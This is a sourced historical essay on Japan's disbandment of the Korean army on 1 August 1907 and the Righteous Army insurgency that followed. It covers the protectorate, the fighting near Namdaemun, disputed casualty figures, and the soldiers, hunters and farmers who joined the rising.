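# The disbandment of the Korean army and the Righteous Army insurgency, 1907–1910

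## What was Korea's position before its army was dissolved?

The Righteous Army insurgency of 1907–1910 was a guerrilla war between Korean volunteer bands and the Japanese forces stationed in Korea. Koreans called the bands *ŭibyŏng* (also spelled *uibyeong*), "righteous armies", an old name for volunteers who rose against invaders. There had been smaller risings for years, but the fighting spread through the country after 1 August 1907, when Japan dissolved the Korean army and some of the dismissed soldiers took up arms. Japan had largely suppressed the bands by the time it annexed Korea in August 1910.

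By early 1907, before the Korean army was dissolved, Japan already held a good deal of control over Korea. We need to know the extent of that control to judge what Koreans gained or lost by fighting. When a weaker people resists a stronger state that claims to be its guardian, the resistance may deepen that state's control, delay it, or do little more than supply a reason for steps the state had already planned.

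### The protectorate

Korea was a Japanese protectorate. It still had its own emperor, Kojong, and its own cabinet and laws, but in a protectorate a stronger state controls foreign relations and often much else. Japan had won this position in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, fought over Korea and Manchuria. Japanese troops occupied Seoul when the war broke out, and Japan kept a garrison in Korea after the peace.

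An agreement dated 17 November 1905 made Korea a Japanese protectorate. In the English text reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian (1905), Japan took "control and direction" of Korea's external relations, and Korea undertook to make no international engagement except through the Japanese government. A Japanese resident general was to live in Seoul, with a right of private audience with the emperor, and residents under him were to take over the work of the Japanese consuls. Japan undertook to "maintain the welfare and dignity of the Imperial House of Korea", and the arrangement was to last only until Korea had "attained national strength". The agreement contained no test of national strength and appointed nobody to apply one, so in practice Japan could decide for itself when the protectorate would end.

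None of the treaty's five articles gave Japan control of the Korean army, police or courts. The resident general was there "primarily" for diplomatic business, but in practice that wording left him much room to act beyond diplomacy. In a declaration to the other powers, Japan asserted a paramount interest in Korea's political and military affairs, and said that advice alone had failed and that the Korean emperor's government agreed the new measure was necessary. Emperor Kojong's actions suggest that he did not agree. Ki-Seok Kim's *Emperor Gwangmu's Diplomatic Struggles to Protect His Sovereignty before and after 1905* draws on American diplomatic records to argue that he consistently used diplomacy to protect his sovereignty, and that he proclaimed the treaty forced and void.

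On 1 February 1906 Japan closed its legation in Seoul and opened the Residency-General, the office that supervised the Korean government until 1910. Wilson (1906), in *Chargé Wilson to the Secretary of State*, forwarded to Washington the notice that foreign consuls who had dealt directly with the Korean government on local business would now deal with Japanese officials. The founding ordinance, printed in *Treaty between Japan and Corea*, also provided for residencies in Seoul and six other named towns, among them Chemulpo (now Incheon) and Fusan (Pusan).

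The first resident general was Itō Hirobumi, a civilian who had served four times as Japan's prime minister. Before he left Tokyo, he told the Privy Council, the Japanese emperor's advisory body, that he meant to be a leader and adviser and to improve Korea's administration, a role that went well beyond diplomacy. He also insisted on and received the power to use and command the army in Korea, which JACAR, the Japanese archive of Asian historical records, describes as exceptional for a civil official.

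This put Itō above General Hasegawa Yoshimichi, commander of the garrison army. In November 1905 Hasegawa had recommended relying on military administration for some time and giving all police powers to the Japanese military police. Itō set that plan aside in early 1906. He feared that open military rule would bring protests from Britain and the United States, and he warned the garrison that foreign governments were watching it. He planned instead to work from inside the Korean state. He told Japanese judicial officers in Korean employ that in finance and police work, Japanese would do the work but it would go out in Koreans' names. Itō and Hasegawa disagreed about method, but neither proposed to leave Korea's internal affairs to Koreans.

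### Soldiers and police in early 1907

The Korean army had two main parts, and both were weak. The provincial garrisons (*chinwidae*) policed the countryside and put down revolts. They shrank from 18 battalions and about 18,000 men in August 1901 to eight battalions and perhaps fewer than 3,000 men after the Russo-Japanese War. The capital guards (*siwidae*) protected Seoul and the palace. In April 1907 the government regrouped them into a mixed brigade of two infantry regiments and smaller artillery, cavalry and engineer units.

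The army's total size is less certain. The anonymous military-history blog mystorage95 gives it an organised strength of about 28,000 in 1902, and reports that the Japanese legation put the real number nearer 16,000 in 1904. An unsigned page at xxg.pages.dev gives the capital guards about 3,000 men in February 1902. These sources are weak and their figures predate 1907 by some years, so they give only a rough idea of the army's size that year. Still, it is fairly clear that the army was being reduced. Early in 1904 the garrison army's first chief of staff, Saitō Rikisaburō, had written that Japanese forces should gradually reduce Korea's military capability, and most of that work was complete before anyone ordered the army dissolved.

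Japan's garrison army in Korea was a regular force formed in March 1904. A post-war reduction that began in 1907 cut it to a single division on a peacetime footing. The kempeitai, the Japanese military police, was attached to this army. Its members, called kempei, were first sent to Korea in 1896 to guard the telegraph line between Seoul and Pusan. During the war with Russia they also spread out along the railways and took on ordinary police work among Koreans. Itō cut their branch stations from 56 to 32, and at the end of 1906 they numbered fewer than 300. Japan greatly expanded the force later, in response to the insurgency.

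Itō preferred the Korean civil police. In February 1905 the Korean government had hired Maruyama Shigetoshi of the Tokyo police as its police adviser, apparently in part because it hoped a stronger force of its own would keep the kempeitai from doing all the police work in the country. More advisers followed, and under Itō they became the centre of the police system.

| Police in Korea | 1904 | 1905 | 1906 |
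|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans in the Korean police | 2,250 | 1,728 | 2,737 |
| Japanese in the Korean police | none | 109 | 667 |
| Kempei | 311 | 318 | 284 |
| Japanese consular police (under the Residency-General from December 1905) | 254 | 268 | 499 |

The advisory police placed their branches alongside the Korean ones, often in the same building. There were about 450 police stations, one or two to a county, which was sparse coverage for a mountainous country. Besides keeping order, the advisers were to help reduce the powers of the county magistrates. These magistrates, the throne's local representatives, had traditionally acted as policeman, judge and tax collector, and many used those powers for extortion. Itō wanted to take all three functions away from them. From 1906 provincial governors had to handle lawsuits together with a representative of the police advisers, and new revenue officers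 displaced the magistrates from tax collection. Complaints about Japanese interference in trials came from all over the country. By 1907 even villagers far from Seoul who had never seen a Japanese soldier could encounter Japanese control in a court case or a tax demand.

### Martial law and its grievances

Many Korean villagers saw Japanese soldiers during the war with Russia, when the army took land for bases and a railway and conscripted Korean labourers. Riots followed in the centre and south, especially around Seoul, and from about August 1904 in the north too. In July 1904 the Japanese garrison commander posted military regulations along the main railways and telegraph lines without consulting the Korean government, and by November they covered the whole country.

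The regulations made each town or village responsible for the track and wire within its boundaries. Anyone who damaged them faced death, as did anyone who sheltered the culprit, and the Japanese army paid informers. Between July 1904 and October 1905, Japanese courts martial sentenced 257 Koreans and executed 35 of them. Korean ministers protested that the trials were unfair and asked for their own officials to attend. The Japanese replied that Korea could not claim this as a right. In the north-eastern province of Hamgyŏng, where Japanese and Russian troops had fought, the army also declared an occupied zone and gave itself a veto over the appointment of local officials.

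These numbers include only formal sentences and are small compared with what came after 1907. But they show that Japan was already executing Koreans under its own military law, and holding whole communities responsible for sabotage, three years before it dissolved the Korean army, so those methods cannot have originated with the insurgency. The Japanese army had also noticed that unrest could be useful. In September 1905, after the war had ended, the garrison's chief of staff, Ōtani Kikuzō, advised leaving the partisans alone for a while because Korea's evident inability to suppress them was a reason to keep Japanese troops in the country.

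In August 1906 Itō reduced the penalties under the regulations, abolishing the death sentence, but this did little for Japan's reputation. F. A. M'Kenzie, a correspondent for the London *Daily Mail*, travelled through the country that year and wrote in *The Tragedy of Korea* (1906) that the common people had welcomed the Japanese in 1904 and now hated them. He described families whom Japanese settlers had driven from their homes, farmland that the army had taken as a military necessity and then let to Japanese tenants, and labourers whom soldiers or police still forced to work on the northern railway. He mostly blamed the military and thought that Itō would have preferred better conduct. Much of this is hearsay, and many of his foreign informants had their own quarrels with the Japanese. Still, he looked for witnesses on the other side and found four Westerners who would defend Japanese policy: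 an American official in Japanese service and three tradesmen who did good business with the authorities.

Some Koreans sided with Japan. The best organised of them belonged to the Ilchinhoe (also spelled Iljinhoe), a political society founded in 1904 that petitioned for union with Japan in 1909. The website Weapons and Warfare describes Japanese expansionists supporting a Korean group of this kind to make a takeover look popular. That may well be true of the backers, but it explains little about the members, many of whom came out of Tonghak, a religious movement whose rebellion the monarchy had crushed with foreign help in 1894, and had little reason to support the old order. The insurgents still considered them traitors.

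### Earlier righteous armies

Koreans who wanted to fight had a model in the volunteer bands of 1592. When Japan invaded that year and the royal armies collapsed, local scholars and retired officials raised bands of peasants, and even of Buddhist monks, who harassed the Japanese supply lines. The court came to recognise these bands as public forces. Volunteers rose again, with less effect, against the Manchu invasions of the seventeenth century. The tradition therefore made it legitimate for a private man to take up arms in the king's name when the state's army failed.

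Suncheon City's *대한제국기 의병항쟁*, a local history in Korean, divides the modern risings into three waves. In 1895 a group of Japanese murdered Kojong's queen, and a reforming cabinet ordered men to cut off their topknots, which Confucians regarded as an assault on filial duty. These events set off the first wave. Most of the bands broke up in 1896, after Kojong escaped to the Russian legation and withdrew the order. The second wave followed the agreements that Japan imposed in 1904 and 1905. In May 1906 a force under Min Chong-sik seized Hongsŏng, in Ch'ungch'ŏng province, before Japanese troops and military police defeated it.

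A month later Ch'oe Ik-hyŏn, a famous Confucian scholar in his seventies, raised a band at Sunchang, in the south-western province of Chŏlla. Korean government troops soon moved against him, and he surrendered because his ethics forbade him to fight his king. The Japanese sent him to the island of Tsushima, where he went on hunger strike and died within months. Any loyalist rising in the protectorate faced the same problem. As long as the emperor had an army and Japan could steer his government, the rebels might have to fight the emperor's own soldiers. The dissolution of the army in August 1907 largely removed this obstacle, and some of the former soldiers joined the rebels. Leadership was also shifting from eminent scholars to obscure gentry and peasants, who were less likely to refuse to fight the emperor's troops.

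### July 1907

The crisis that ended with the army's dissolution began when Kojong secretly sent envoys to the Second Peace Conference at The Hague to declare the 1905 agreement invalid. The conference refused to admit them on the ground that Korea no longer had diplomatic standing. In Tokyo, elder statesmen and ministers used the mission to justify demands for wider powers. In Seoul, Kojong's own cabinet told him that he had endangered the nation, and on 19 July he abdicated in favour of the crown prince, Sunjong. Itō denied any part in the abdication, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907), which also reported riots in Seoul and a mutiny among some Korean troops. A cable of 20 July in Papers Past's *Korea and Japan* weakens that denial, reporting that Kojong had asked Itō to intervene with the ministers and Itō had refused. On 24 July the Korean prime minister, Yi Wan-yong,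 signed a new agreement. Under its terms, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1907* (1907), Korea could pass no law and take no important administrative measure without the resident general's prior assent. He also gained a veto over the appointment and dismissal of high officials, and Korea had to appoint the Japanese he recommended to government posts. *Foreign Affairs*, a contemporary survey by political scientists, likened the result to Tunisia, where France governed behind a native ruler. JACAR's *Signing the third Korea-Japan Agreement* (1907) calls the Korean government nominal from then on. None of the agreement's seven published articles mentioned the army, but the order dissolving it came about a week later.

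## Why did Japan dissolve the Korean army, and what happened in Seoul on 1 August 1907?

The agreement of 24 July 1907 came with a memorandum that Itō and Yi Wan-yong did not publish. It required the Korean government to cut the army down to one battalion, set up new courts and prisons with Japanese in the senior posts, and appoint a Japanese vice minister in every department and a Japanese police chief in every province.

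English translations differ on that battalion. In some, it stays to guard the palace, but in another, the Korean government is to disband "the first battalion", which guarded the emperor. The Japanese text confirms that one army battalion was to be kept (陸軍一大隊ヲ存シテ) to guard the palace and the rest disbanded. The mistake seems to come from reading 一大隊 ("one battalion") as "the first battalion".

Later events agree with the Japanese text. Fujimura Michio, in *韓国侍従武官からみた日本の韓国併合* (1972), an edition of the memoirs of a Korean imperial aide-de-camp, records that Japan demanded the dissolution of every unit except the 2nd Battalion of the 2nd Guard Regiment. That battalion was still guarding the palace years later. The memorandum also provided that educated officers whom Korea did not need would go to Japanese units for practical training, and that Japan would arrange to train new Korean officers.

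The army Japan now meant to dissolve was small, probably between 6,000 and 9,000 men. Fujimura puts the guard brigade in Seoul at about 4,000 men and the eight provincial battalions at 4,800. Other estimates for the provincial garrisons are below 3,000, and the British consul general thought about 3,000 Korean soldiers remained in the capital in late July.

### The reasons Japan gave

Sunjong, emperor for less than two weeks, ordered the army disbanded on the night of 31 July in a rescript, a formal command in his own name. Korean historians hold that the Japanese obtained it by threats. In it, he said that the country was in difficulties and had to cut needless expense for the sake of the people's welfare, and that the existing army of hired soldiers could not properly defend the country. He said he would reform the military system, train officers and later introduce conscription, so that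 Korea would eventually have a stronger army.

Some of this was true. The soldiers were paid volunteers and had no chance of defending Korea against a great power, but Japan had done a good deal to weaken them. In April 1905 it forced Korea to cut its army by about half, from 17,240 men the year before. Yamagata Aritomo, a field marshal and one of Japan's elder statesmen, apparently disliked the cut and rebuked Hasegawa for it. Fujimura quotes a letter of May 1905 in which Hasegawa complained about the rebuke, saying that ministers had settled the reduction as national policy at a conference before the Japanese emperor, which Yamagata had attended.

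The cost argument is harder to judge. A press cable sent from Seoul on 29 July, printed in the Ashburton Guardian's *Korean Affairs* (1907), reported that Itō was gradually disbanding the Korean army and replacing it with an equal number of Japanese. This may have saved the Korean treasury some money, but the country would have had as many soldiers as before, now under Hasegawa's command.

The promised better army never came. In July 1909 Itō called the Korean military academy child's play and argued that one infantry battalion and one company of cavalry did not need a war ministry. He had both the academy and the ministry abolished. Japan then took 35 Korean cadets for training, and annexation ended the separate scheme for Korean students a year later. It is hard to believe that Itō meant the promise in 1907 and gave it up only after former soldiers had joined a rebellion. The memorandum,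 a private working document between him and the Korean premier, provided for officer training but contained no conscription law and no new army.

### Soldiers and the abdication

Historians have mostly looked for the real reason in the two weeks before the rescript, when some Korean soldiers sided with the crowds protesting against Kojong's abdication. The trouble started inside the palace. According to a contemporary Korean chronicle that Fujimura quotes, an officer named Im Chae-dŏk was on duty there on the night of 17 July when the war minister, Yi Pyŏng-mu, told him to open the gates to seventy military police. Im refused, answering that armed men could enter the palace only on the emperor's own command, not on a minister's order.

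Two days later about a hundred armed soldiers attacked a police post at Chongno, in central Seoul. Korean accounts link some of them to the battalion that Im commanded. Katayama Yoshitaka's study of how Britain and Japan handled the Hague affair and the agreement that followed, *ハーグ密使事件・第三次日韓協約をめぐる日英関係* (2009), describes the reports that reached Tokyo and London. Itō reported four Japanese policemen dead and more than thirty wounded on 19 July. Henry Cockburn, the British consul general, reported another large fight on the afternoon of the 20th, with ten policemen dead and thirty wounded. Some of these casualties may appear in both reports.

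Cockburn was not hostile to Japanese rule, and he later praised Itō's handling of the crisis. But on or about 21 July he wrote that the Japanese had been quite unprepared for resistance from the Korean army, and that they were disarming the troops bit by bit but had not got far enough. The disarming of the guards had therefore begun before Itō and Yi Wan-yong agreed on the memorandum.

The Korean government meanwhile arrested several officials and officers on suspicion of plotting a coup to bring down Yi Wan-yong's cabinet and stop the abdication. Im, who held the palace gates, and Yi Hŭi-du, the general who ran the war ministry's military affairs bureau, both lost their commissions, and on 25 July a military court sentenced them to eighty strokes each. The Japanese now saw a danger from officers as well as from a few angry privates.

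The usual inference is that Japan wanted no armed rival in the capital and acted when it saw one forming. This inference rests on timing, but it is a good one. Japan had been shrinking the Korean army since 1905 and would probably have continued to do so gradually, but the July fighting, in which soldiers resisted the abdication, seems to have prompted it to abolish nearly the whole army within a fortnight.

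### The order and the muster

Japan prepared for trouble by concentrating its 13th Division at Seoul, bringing more troops from Japan for towns such as Taegu and P'yŏngyang, and stationing warships off the coast. Itō, the resident general, also obtained a written request from the Korean premier, Yi Wan-yong, to use Japanese forces against any disorder that the disbandment might cause.

Itō could already call out Hasegawa's troops without this letter, and since August 1906 Hasegawa had been free to use them in an emergency and report afterwards. But the letter allowed Japanese soldiers, if they had to fire on Korean soldiers, to claim that they were acting at the request of Korea's own government. F. A. McKenzie's *The Tragedy of Korea* (1908) treats the letter as a needless insult added to the rescript, but it was probably a calculated move by Itō to extend his practice of acting in Koreans'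 names to the use of armed force.

Early on 1 August, in the rain, the senior officers of the guards went to Hasegawa's residence. There Yi Pyŏng-mu, the minister who had failed to get the palace gates opened two weeks before, read them the rescript. *Disbanding the Korean Imperial Army*, a short account by Min, a South Korean reserve general, describes the officers as shocked and angry. The Japanese had expected this and kept them surrounded. The officers then went back to their barracks and told their men to come to the training ground without weapons, for physical exercises.

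The men who came found Japanese troops around the ground. The vice minister of war, Han Chin-ch'ang, announced the disbandment, and each man received what the government called grace money. According to Min, non-commissioned officers got 80 won and private soldiers got 50 or 25, depending on how long they had served. While the men stood in line for the money, officials took their caps, badges and bayonets, so most of them were discharged and disarmed within minutes of the announcement. The plan worked fairly well as a way to disarm several thousand soldiers. Most of the Seoul garrison did not fight, but two battalions had not arrived.

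### Major Pak Sŭnghwan

One of the missing units was the 1st Battalion of the 1st Guard Regiment, whose barracks stood near the West Gate, a short way from Namdaemun. Its commander, Major Pak Sŭnghwan, was 37 and had graduated from the Korean military academy ten years earlier. Korean biographies report that in July he considered using force to restore Kojong but held back for fear that the emperor would be harmed.

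Pak pleaded illness and sent a subordinate to Hasegawa's residence in his place. When the subordinate returned with the news, Pak called his officers together and, according to the fuller Korean accounts, had them return the battalion's weapons to the armoury. He shot himself as his men were getting ready to leave for the training ground. He left a note to the effect that he had failed to defend the country as a soldier and failed in loyalty as a subject.

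The mutiny looks like the soldiers' own reaction to Pak's death, so in a sense he started the battle, as later writers often say. But he left no instruction to fight, and if he did order the weapons back into the armoury, he had already carried out the part of the disbandment that mattered most to the Japanese. Probably none of the soldiers' senior officers had planned the mutiny, which may help to explain why it did not spread to the men at the training ground.

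### The fight near Namdaemun

When the soldiers heard what had happened, they turned on the Japanese instructors who had come to lead them away, broke into the armoury and took back their rifles. The news reached the 1st Battalion of the 2nd Guard Regiment in the neighbouring barracks just inside Namdaemun, and the men there armed themselves too. Together the two battalions had perhaps 1,200 men, though by some reports not all had firearms. They posted sentries around their barracks and fired from the windows at any Japanese they saw.

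The first Japanese troops to attack them fell back. At about half past nine a larger force from the Japanese 51st Infantry Regiment, some 1,100 men in all, placed three machine guns on the gate and the wall beside it to fire down on the barracks while infantry attacked from the front. The Japanese also threw explosives into the buildings. Captain Kajiwara, who had made his name in the war with Russia, died leading an assault. Nam Sang-dŏk, a junior Korean officer who had taken command of the men near the gate, was also killed. The Koreans had only the cartridges they had found in the armoury, and these began to run out. According to McKenzie, the fight ended at about noon with a bayonet charge from the rear. He adds that for a few days afterwards the Japanese spoke of Koreans with more respect than before.

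McKenzie writes that the officers learned on 1 August that they were to muster their men the next morning, but Min puts the muster at ten o'clock the same day, and other Korean accounts put it at eight. The Korean accounts must be right about the day, since the men at the training ground heard the firing from Namdaemun during the ceremony. The officers therefore had two or three hours at most to organise resistance, with Japanese soldiers watching them, rather than a whole night. McKenzie also writes that Pak attended the reading and returned to his barracks in despair. The Korean accounts, which name the man Pak sent instead, are more convincing on this too.

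Accounts of the fighting itself differ less. McKenzie says it lasted from 8.30 until noon. Korean historians say Pak's battalion held out for four hours, until 11.40, and the barracks near the gate for about three. "Four hours" is probably a rounded figure, since it would put the start at 7.40, before some of the same historians say the muster began. A start soon after eight would fit most of the evidence.

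### The afternoon and night

Japanese soldiers searched the surrounding streets for mutineers who had taken off their uniforms and hidden in private houses. Korean historians hold that many of the Korean dead were killed in these searches rather than in the battle, and that the Japanese burned hundreds of houses. They also mention one soldier with more than twenty bayonet wounds. McKenzie, however, wrote that the Japanese soldiers behaved well that day and looked after the wounded. His account carries some weight because he was a severe critic of Japan by 1908 and had no reason to flatter its army. But his preface claims direct observation chiefly for the countryside rebellion later that year, so he may have relied on other people in Seoul for the events of 1 August. Both accounts may be partly right, since Japanese soldiers could have treated the wounded decently at the barracks and still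 killed people in the back streets.

McKenzie did condemn the conduct of Japanese civilians. That night, gangs from the Japanese quarter went looking for anyone they took for a rebel. They beat and stabbed their victims, with dozens of men attacking a single person. The Residency-General stopped the killing when it found out, and the police arrested some of the attackers. McKenzie did not say how many people died. He evidently stood by the story, because he repeated it in *Korea's Fight for Freedom* in 1920.

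Many of the wounded Koreans reached Severance Hospital, a mission hospital run by Oliver Avison, a North American doctor. Itō visited a few days later, and the Japanese army then gave notice that it would move the patients to a Japanese hospital. Avison recalled that the wounded men and their Korean nurses were afraid.

### Counting the dead

| Account | Korean dead | Korean wounded | Korean prisoners | Japanese dead | Japanese wounded |
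|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean histories, first version | 70 (13 officers, 57 men) | not given | not given | 4 | 40 |
| Korean histories, second version | 68 | over 100 | 516 | not given | not given |
| Min | over 200 | not given | not given | over 100 | not given |

The two versions in the Korean histories differ by only two deaths and may well come from one count. Some of these figures almost certainly came from the Japanese side, since Korean historians use the detailed battle report of 1 August in the Japanese legation's records, and only the captors could have counted 516 prisoners. The Japanese army had an obvious motive to understate its own losses, but its total of four dead is easier to trust because the histories name three of them, including Kajiwara.

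Min wrote to honour the men rather than to establish the numbers, and he gives no source for his much higher figures. A hundred Japanese dead would have been about one in eleven of the men engaged, and a loss that size would have been hard to hide in a city with foreign consuls and newspaper correspondents. He also says Pak's soldiers tore up their grace money before they stormed the armoury, but officials paid it out at the training ground, which those soldiers never reached.

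The lower figures are therefore better for the battle, but they may be too low for the whole day. They probably leave out the people the civilian gangs killed that night, and a Japanese report may not have included everyone who died in the house searches.

By a rough estimate, 1,200 soldiers mutinied. The Japanese killed 68 and captured 516, which leaves about 600. Some of these were wounded and others may never have fought, but several hundred trained soldiers probably slipped out of the barracks on 1 August, and some of them carried on the war outside the capital.

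### The remnant

The battalion that Japan had kept obeyed its orders and took no part in the fighting. Fujimura, who takes his numbers from a 1926 Japanese document on the treatment of former Korean officers, counts 745 men, including officers, in the Korean army after the dissolution. Of about 550 full-time officers, 112 kept their posts at the palace, the war ministry, the academy or the battalion. In December the government added 91 guard cavalry. When Itō closed the ministry and the academy in 1909, he reduced the number of officers to 75.

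This force protected the two emperors and allowed the Japanese to watch them. It employed several hundred soldiers who might otherwise have joined the rebels. It lasted two decades longer than the Korean state, as a ceremonial guard with rifles but no ammunition. The colonial government dissolved it in April 1931, when it had about 200 men.

The Japanese dissolved the provincial battalions one after another between 3 August and 3 September, starting at Pukch'ŏng in the north-east, and used much the same deception as in Seoul. But the plan had depended on secrecy, which was gone after 1 August. The soldiers in the provinces had time to hear what had happened at Namdaemun, and those at Wŏnju and on Kanghwa island mutinied.

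## How did the rising spread, and who joined it?

The garrison at Wŏnju, a market town in the mountains east of Seoul, mutinied on 5 August 1907, four days after the fighting near Namdaemun. Min Kŭngho, a sergeant-major, led the mutiny. The soldiers opened the armoury, gave rifles to townspeople who wanted to fight, and went into the hills, where Min became one of the best-known commanders of the rising.

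Sim Ch'ŏlgi (2016), in *광무황제 강제퇴위 반대운동과 원주의병*, finds that established Righteous Army men led protests in Wŏnju against Kojong's abdication, partly because of their links with opponents of Japan in Seoul. These protests began before the soldiers rose, so Min's men had experienced insurgents to join. Some of them may have been on opposite sides in 1905, when the Wŏnju garrison put down a rising at Chip'yŏng and Yanggŭn, on the road to Seoul. Kim Yong-chan (2011), in *近代朝鮮におけるネイション形成の政治的条件に関する一考察*, points out that late in 1907 former soldiers of the same garrison gathered with the insurgents in that district to march on the capital.

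On 9 August a detachment on Kanghwa, the island at the mouth of the Han River, mutinied too. Its men killed the county magistrate, a member of the Ilchinhoe, fought the Japanese troops who came to disarm them, and escaped by boat to the mainland. Most of the other provincial garrisons gave up their weapons peacefully, so outside Wŏnju and Kanghwa, soldiers who joined the insurgents probably did so alone or in small groups.

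### From the central mountains to the north and south

McKenzie, who was in Seoul at the time, wrote that by the first week of September the trouble covered the eastern provinces from near Pusan to the north of the capital. The insurgents first gathered in mountains 80 to 90 miles east of Seoul, and when Japanese reinforcements arrived they withdrew to passes further back. They signalled to one another from the hilltops, which helped them avoid the troops and attack undefended places.

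Yi Kangnyŏn, a leader in these mountains with a military background, wrote more proclamations than any other insurgent commander of the period. Kang Min-gu (2021), in *의병장 李康秊 檄文類의 가치와 의미*, counts sixteen. Two are dated to the seventh month of 1907. If these are lunar dates, as is likely, Yi wrote them on 14 and 21 August, soon after the Wŏnju mutiny. They justified the rising and asked for men and supplies. Kang argues that leaders needed the help of local scholars to get either, and that writing was still the way to win the scholars over. So even a capable soldier like Yi had to show he could compose a proper appeal in classical style.

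The rising came later to Hamgyŏng province, in the far north-east, which had stayed fairly quiet since the Russo-Japanese War. In November 1907 two hunters, Hong Pŏmdo and Ch'a Tosŏn, led a band into revolt there. In the summer of 1908 other insurgents crossed into the province from Russia's Maritime Province, where nearly 30,000 Koreans had settled by 1904. One of them was An Chunggŭn, who killed Itō in 1909.

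The war peaked last in the south-west. Hong Yŏnggi, in his part of the Suncheon City history, calculates that Chŏlla province had 25 per cent of the clashes in 1908 and 46.6 per cent in 1909. The Japanese army recorded 1,451 clashes nationwide in 1908 and 898 in 1909. If Hong's percentages refer to those totals, the number in Chŏlla rose only from about 360 to about 420, and its share nearly doubled mainly because fighting declined elsewhere. In north-western South Ch'ungch'ŏng, for example, Kim Sanggi's *후기의병기 충남 서북부지역 의병전쟁과 일제의 탄압* (2025) counts 120 clashes over the whole period, with the peak in 1908. The hills there were too low to shelter a long resistance, and it was dying out by early 1910.

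The north still played some part in the rising. Chŏn Pyŏngmu (2022), in *1910년대 사형 순국한 의병 연구*, identified about 225 insurgents in the execution notices in the colonial government's gazette for 1910–1917. Of these, 105 came from the two southern provinces, Kyŏngsang and Chŏlla, and 57 from Hwanghae and P'yŏngan in the north-west.

### Soldiers, and a band at Yanggŭn

The dismissed soldiers brought rifles and some knowledge of how to use them as a group. Reports reached Seoul that former officers were drilling the hunters and organising them into companies. It is less clear how far this went in practice. The best witness is McKenzie, who slipped out of the capital in September 1907 after the Residency-General had refused him a passport. His 1920 book dates the journey to the autumn of 1906, but this must be a mistake, because the same page says the Korean emperor had already lost his throne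 and his army.

After passing through Wŏnju, he found the insurgents at Yanggŭn. Six of them, aged between 18 and 26, lined up in the garden where he was staying and saluted. One wore the uniform of the old army and another a pair of army trousers. Three were labourers. None had leather boots, and their home-made cartridge belts were half empty.

The six men carried five kinds of gun. One had a muzzle-loader, fired with a smouldering cord that he wore wound round his arm. Two had antiquated Korean army rifles, and the others' weapons included a child's sporting gun and a horse-pistol that took rifle cartridges. McKenzie thought none of the weapons was any good. The young man in uniform, a former soldier, acted as sergeant and had evidently tried to teach the others to stand and move like soldiers.

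The band had fought that morning. Its members told McKenzie that 200 of them had faced 40 Japanese, killed four, and lost two dead and three wounded. The next day he asked the villagers at the scene, who said there had been about 20 Japanese, one of whom was slightly hurt in the arm. They said five insurgents had been wounded and the Japanese had killed the two who could not get away. McKenzie had good reason to believe the villagers, because he had treated the three survivors himself and 200 men who had killed twice as many as they lost probably would not have needed to retreat.

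On the evening of the fight, before McKenzie had spoken to the villagers, the officer who had led it visited him. McKenzie asked whether he had posted sentries for the night. The officer had not, because he believed every Korean was keeping watch for him. The district commander came later and complained that, while he was away at home on family business, this subordinate had risked the fight against orders.

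### Hunters and the firearms law

Professional hunters were the other recruits who knew how to shoot. They ranked below ordinary commoners, but villages relied on them to deal with tigers. Kim Yong-chan describes how the state called them up against French troops in 1866 and Americans in 1871, and by 1876 had organised about 30,000 gunners around the country. A hunter who passed the shooting examination could obtain a government post. Reformers abolished the system in 1894–95. When the court restored it in 1896, the Japanese legation suspected the real purpose was to keep unemployed gunners from joining the rebels.

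McKenzie admired the tiger hunters and exaggerated when he wrote that they never missed, but his description of their gun is more useful. It was a long-barrelled percussion weapon that took so long to load that a hunter could fire only once in an attack. One shot might be enough for an ambush from a hillside, but the slow loading was a hopeless disadvantage in a longer fight against infantry with magazine rifles.

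In early September 1907 a new law placed private guns and gunpowder under strict control, and hunters lost their living. The Residency-General feared that civilians had obtained army rifles and were using them or supplying them to the insurgents. Police figures that Kim Yong-chan reproduces add up to nearly 14,000 firearms taken by 30 November, more than 10,000 of them matchlocks.

Hong Pŏmdo's rising followed about two months later, and Kim concludes that the law drove hunters into the war it was supposed to prevent. The evidence for Hamgyŏng is good. Between 11 October and 30 November, police seized about 7,300 guns nationwide, about 5,100 of them in Hamgyŏng's Hamhŭng police district. The colonial government's later history listed the seizure of private guns among the causes of the rising, along with forced haircuts and the conduct of Ilchinhoe members, and the government had no reason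 to invent a grievance against its own police.

The argument does not extend to the whole country. Hunters were already fighting in the mountains east of Seoul before the law could have had much effect. Kim also cites the historian Pak Sŏngsu's explanation that police elsewhere found few guns because the insurgents had them and would not give them up. That is plausible, but the police had taken 6,176 matchlocks before 11 October, and the figures do not show where. Not all the gun owners in Hamhŭng were hunters, since nearly half of the guns seized there were Western-style rifles.

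Hong's band, mostly hunters with some farmers and miners, fought the Japanese about forty times. The men knew the terrain and shot well, but they ran out of money and supplies, and Hong withdrew to Manchuria in March 1910.

### Farmers and scholars

Most insurgents were neither soldiers nor hunters. The best figures on their occupations cover 2,227 men who surrendered in 1908. Pak collected these figures, and Kim Yong-chan reprints them.

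| Occupation | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 1,752 | 78.7% |
| Former soldiers | 152 | 6.8% |
| Merchants | 84 | 3.8% |
| Labourers and unemployed | 80 | 3.6% |
| Hunters | 78 | 3.5% |
| Scholars and teachers | 20 | 0.9% |
| Artisans | 19 | 0.9% |
| Fishermen and others | 42 | 1.9% |

The table probably understates the share of soldiers, because a farmer with a field to go back to had more reason to surrender than a mutineer who might face execution. It also covers little of the south-west. Suncheon City reports that 8,728 insurgents had surrendered by October 1908, and that of the 5,129 who went to police stations, only 65 did so in South Chŏlla. Even so, these biases would have to be very large for farmers to have been a minority.

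McKenzie, by contrast, wrote that the insurgents he met were mostly townsmen from Seoul and that the local villagers had nothing to do with them. But he saw only a few bands, near the capital and within two months of the disbandment, when dismissed soldiers from Seoul would have been most conspicuous. Villagers living near Japanese troops also had good reason to deny knowing the insurgents. Both accounts could be accurate for their time and place if farmers joined as the war spread.

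Scholars had been much more prominent a year earlier. When Min Chong-sik held Hongsŏng in May 1906, his force had about 600 gunners, 200 spearmen and 300 unarmed Confucian scholars. Scholars made up more than a quarter of his men, compared with less than 1% of those who surrendered in 1908. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to be an accident of how they were counted.

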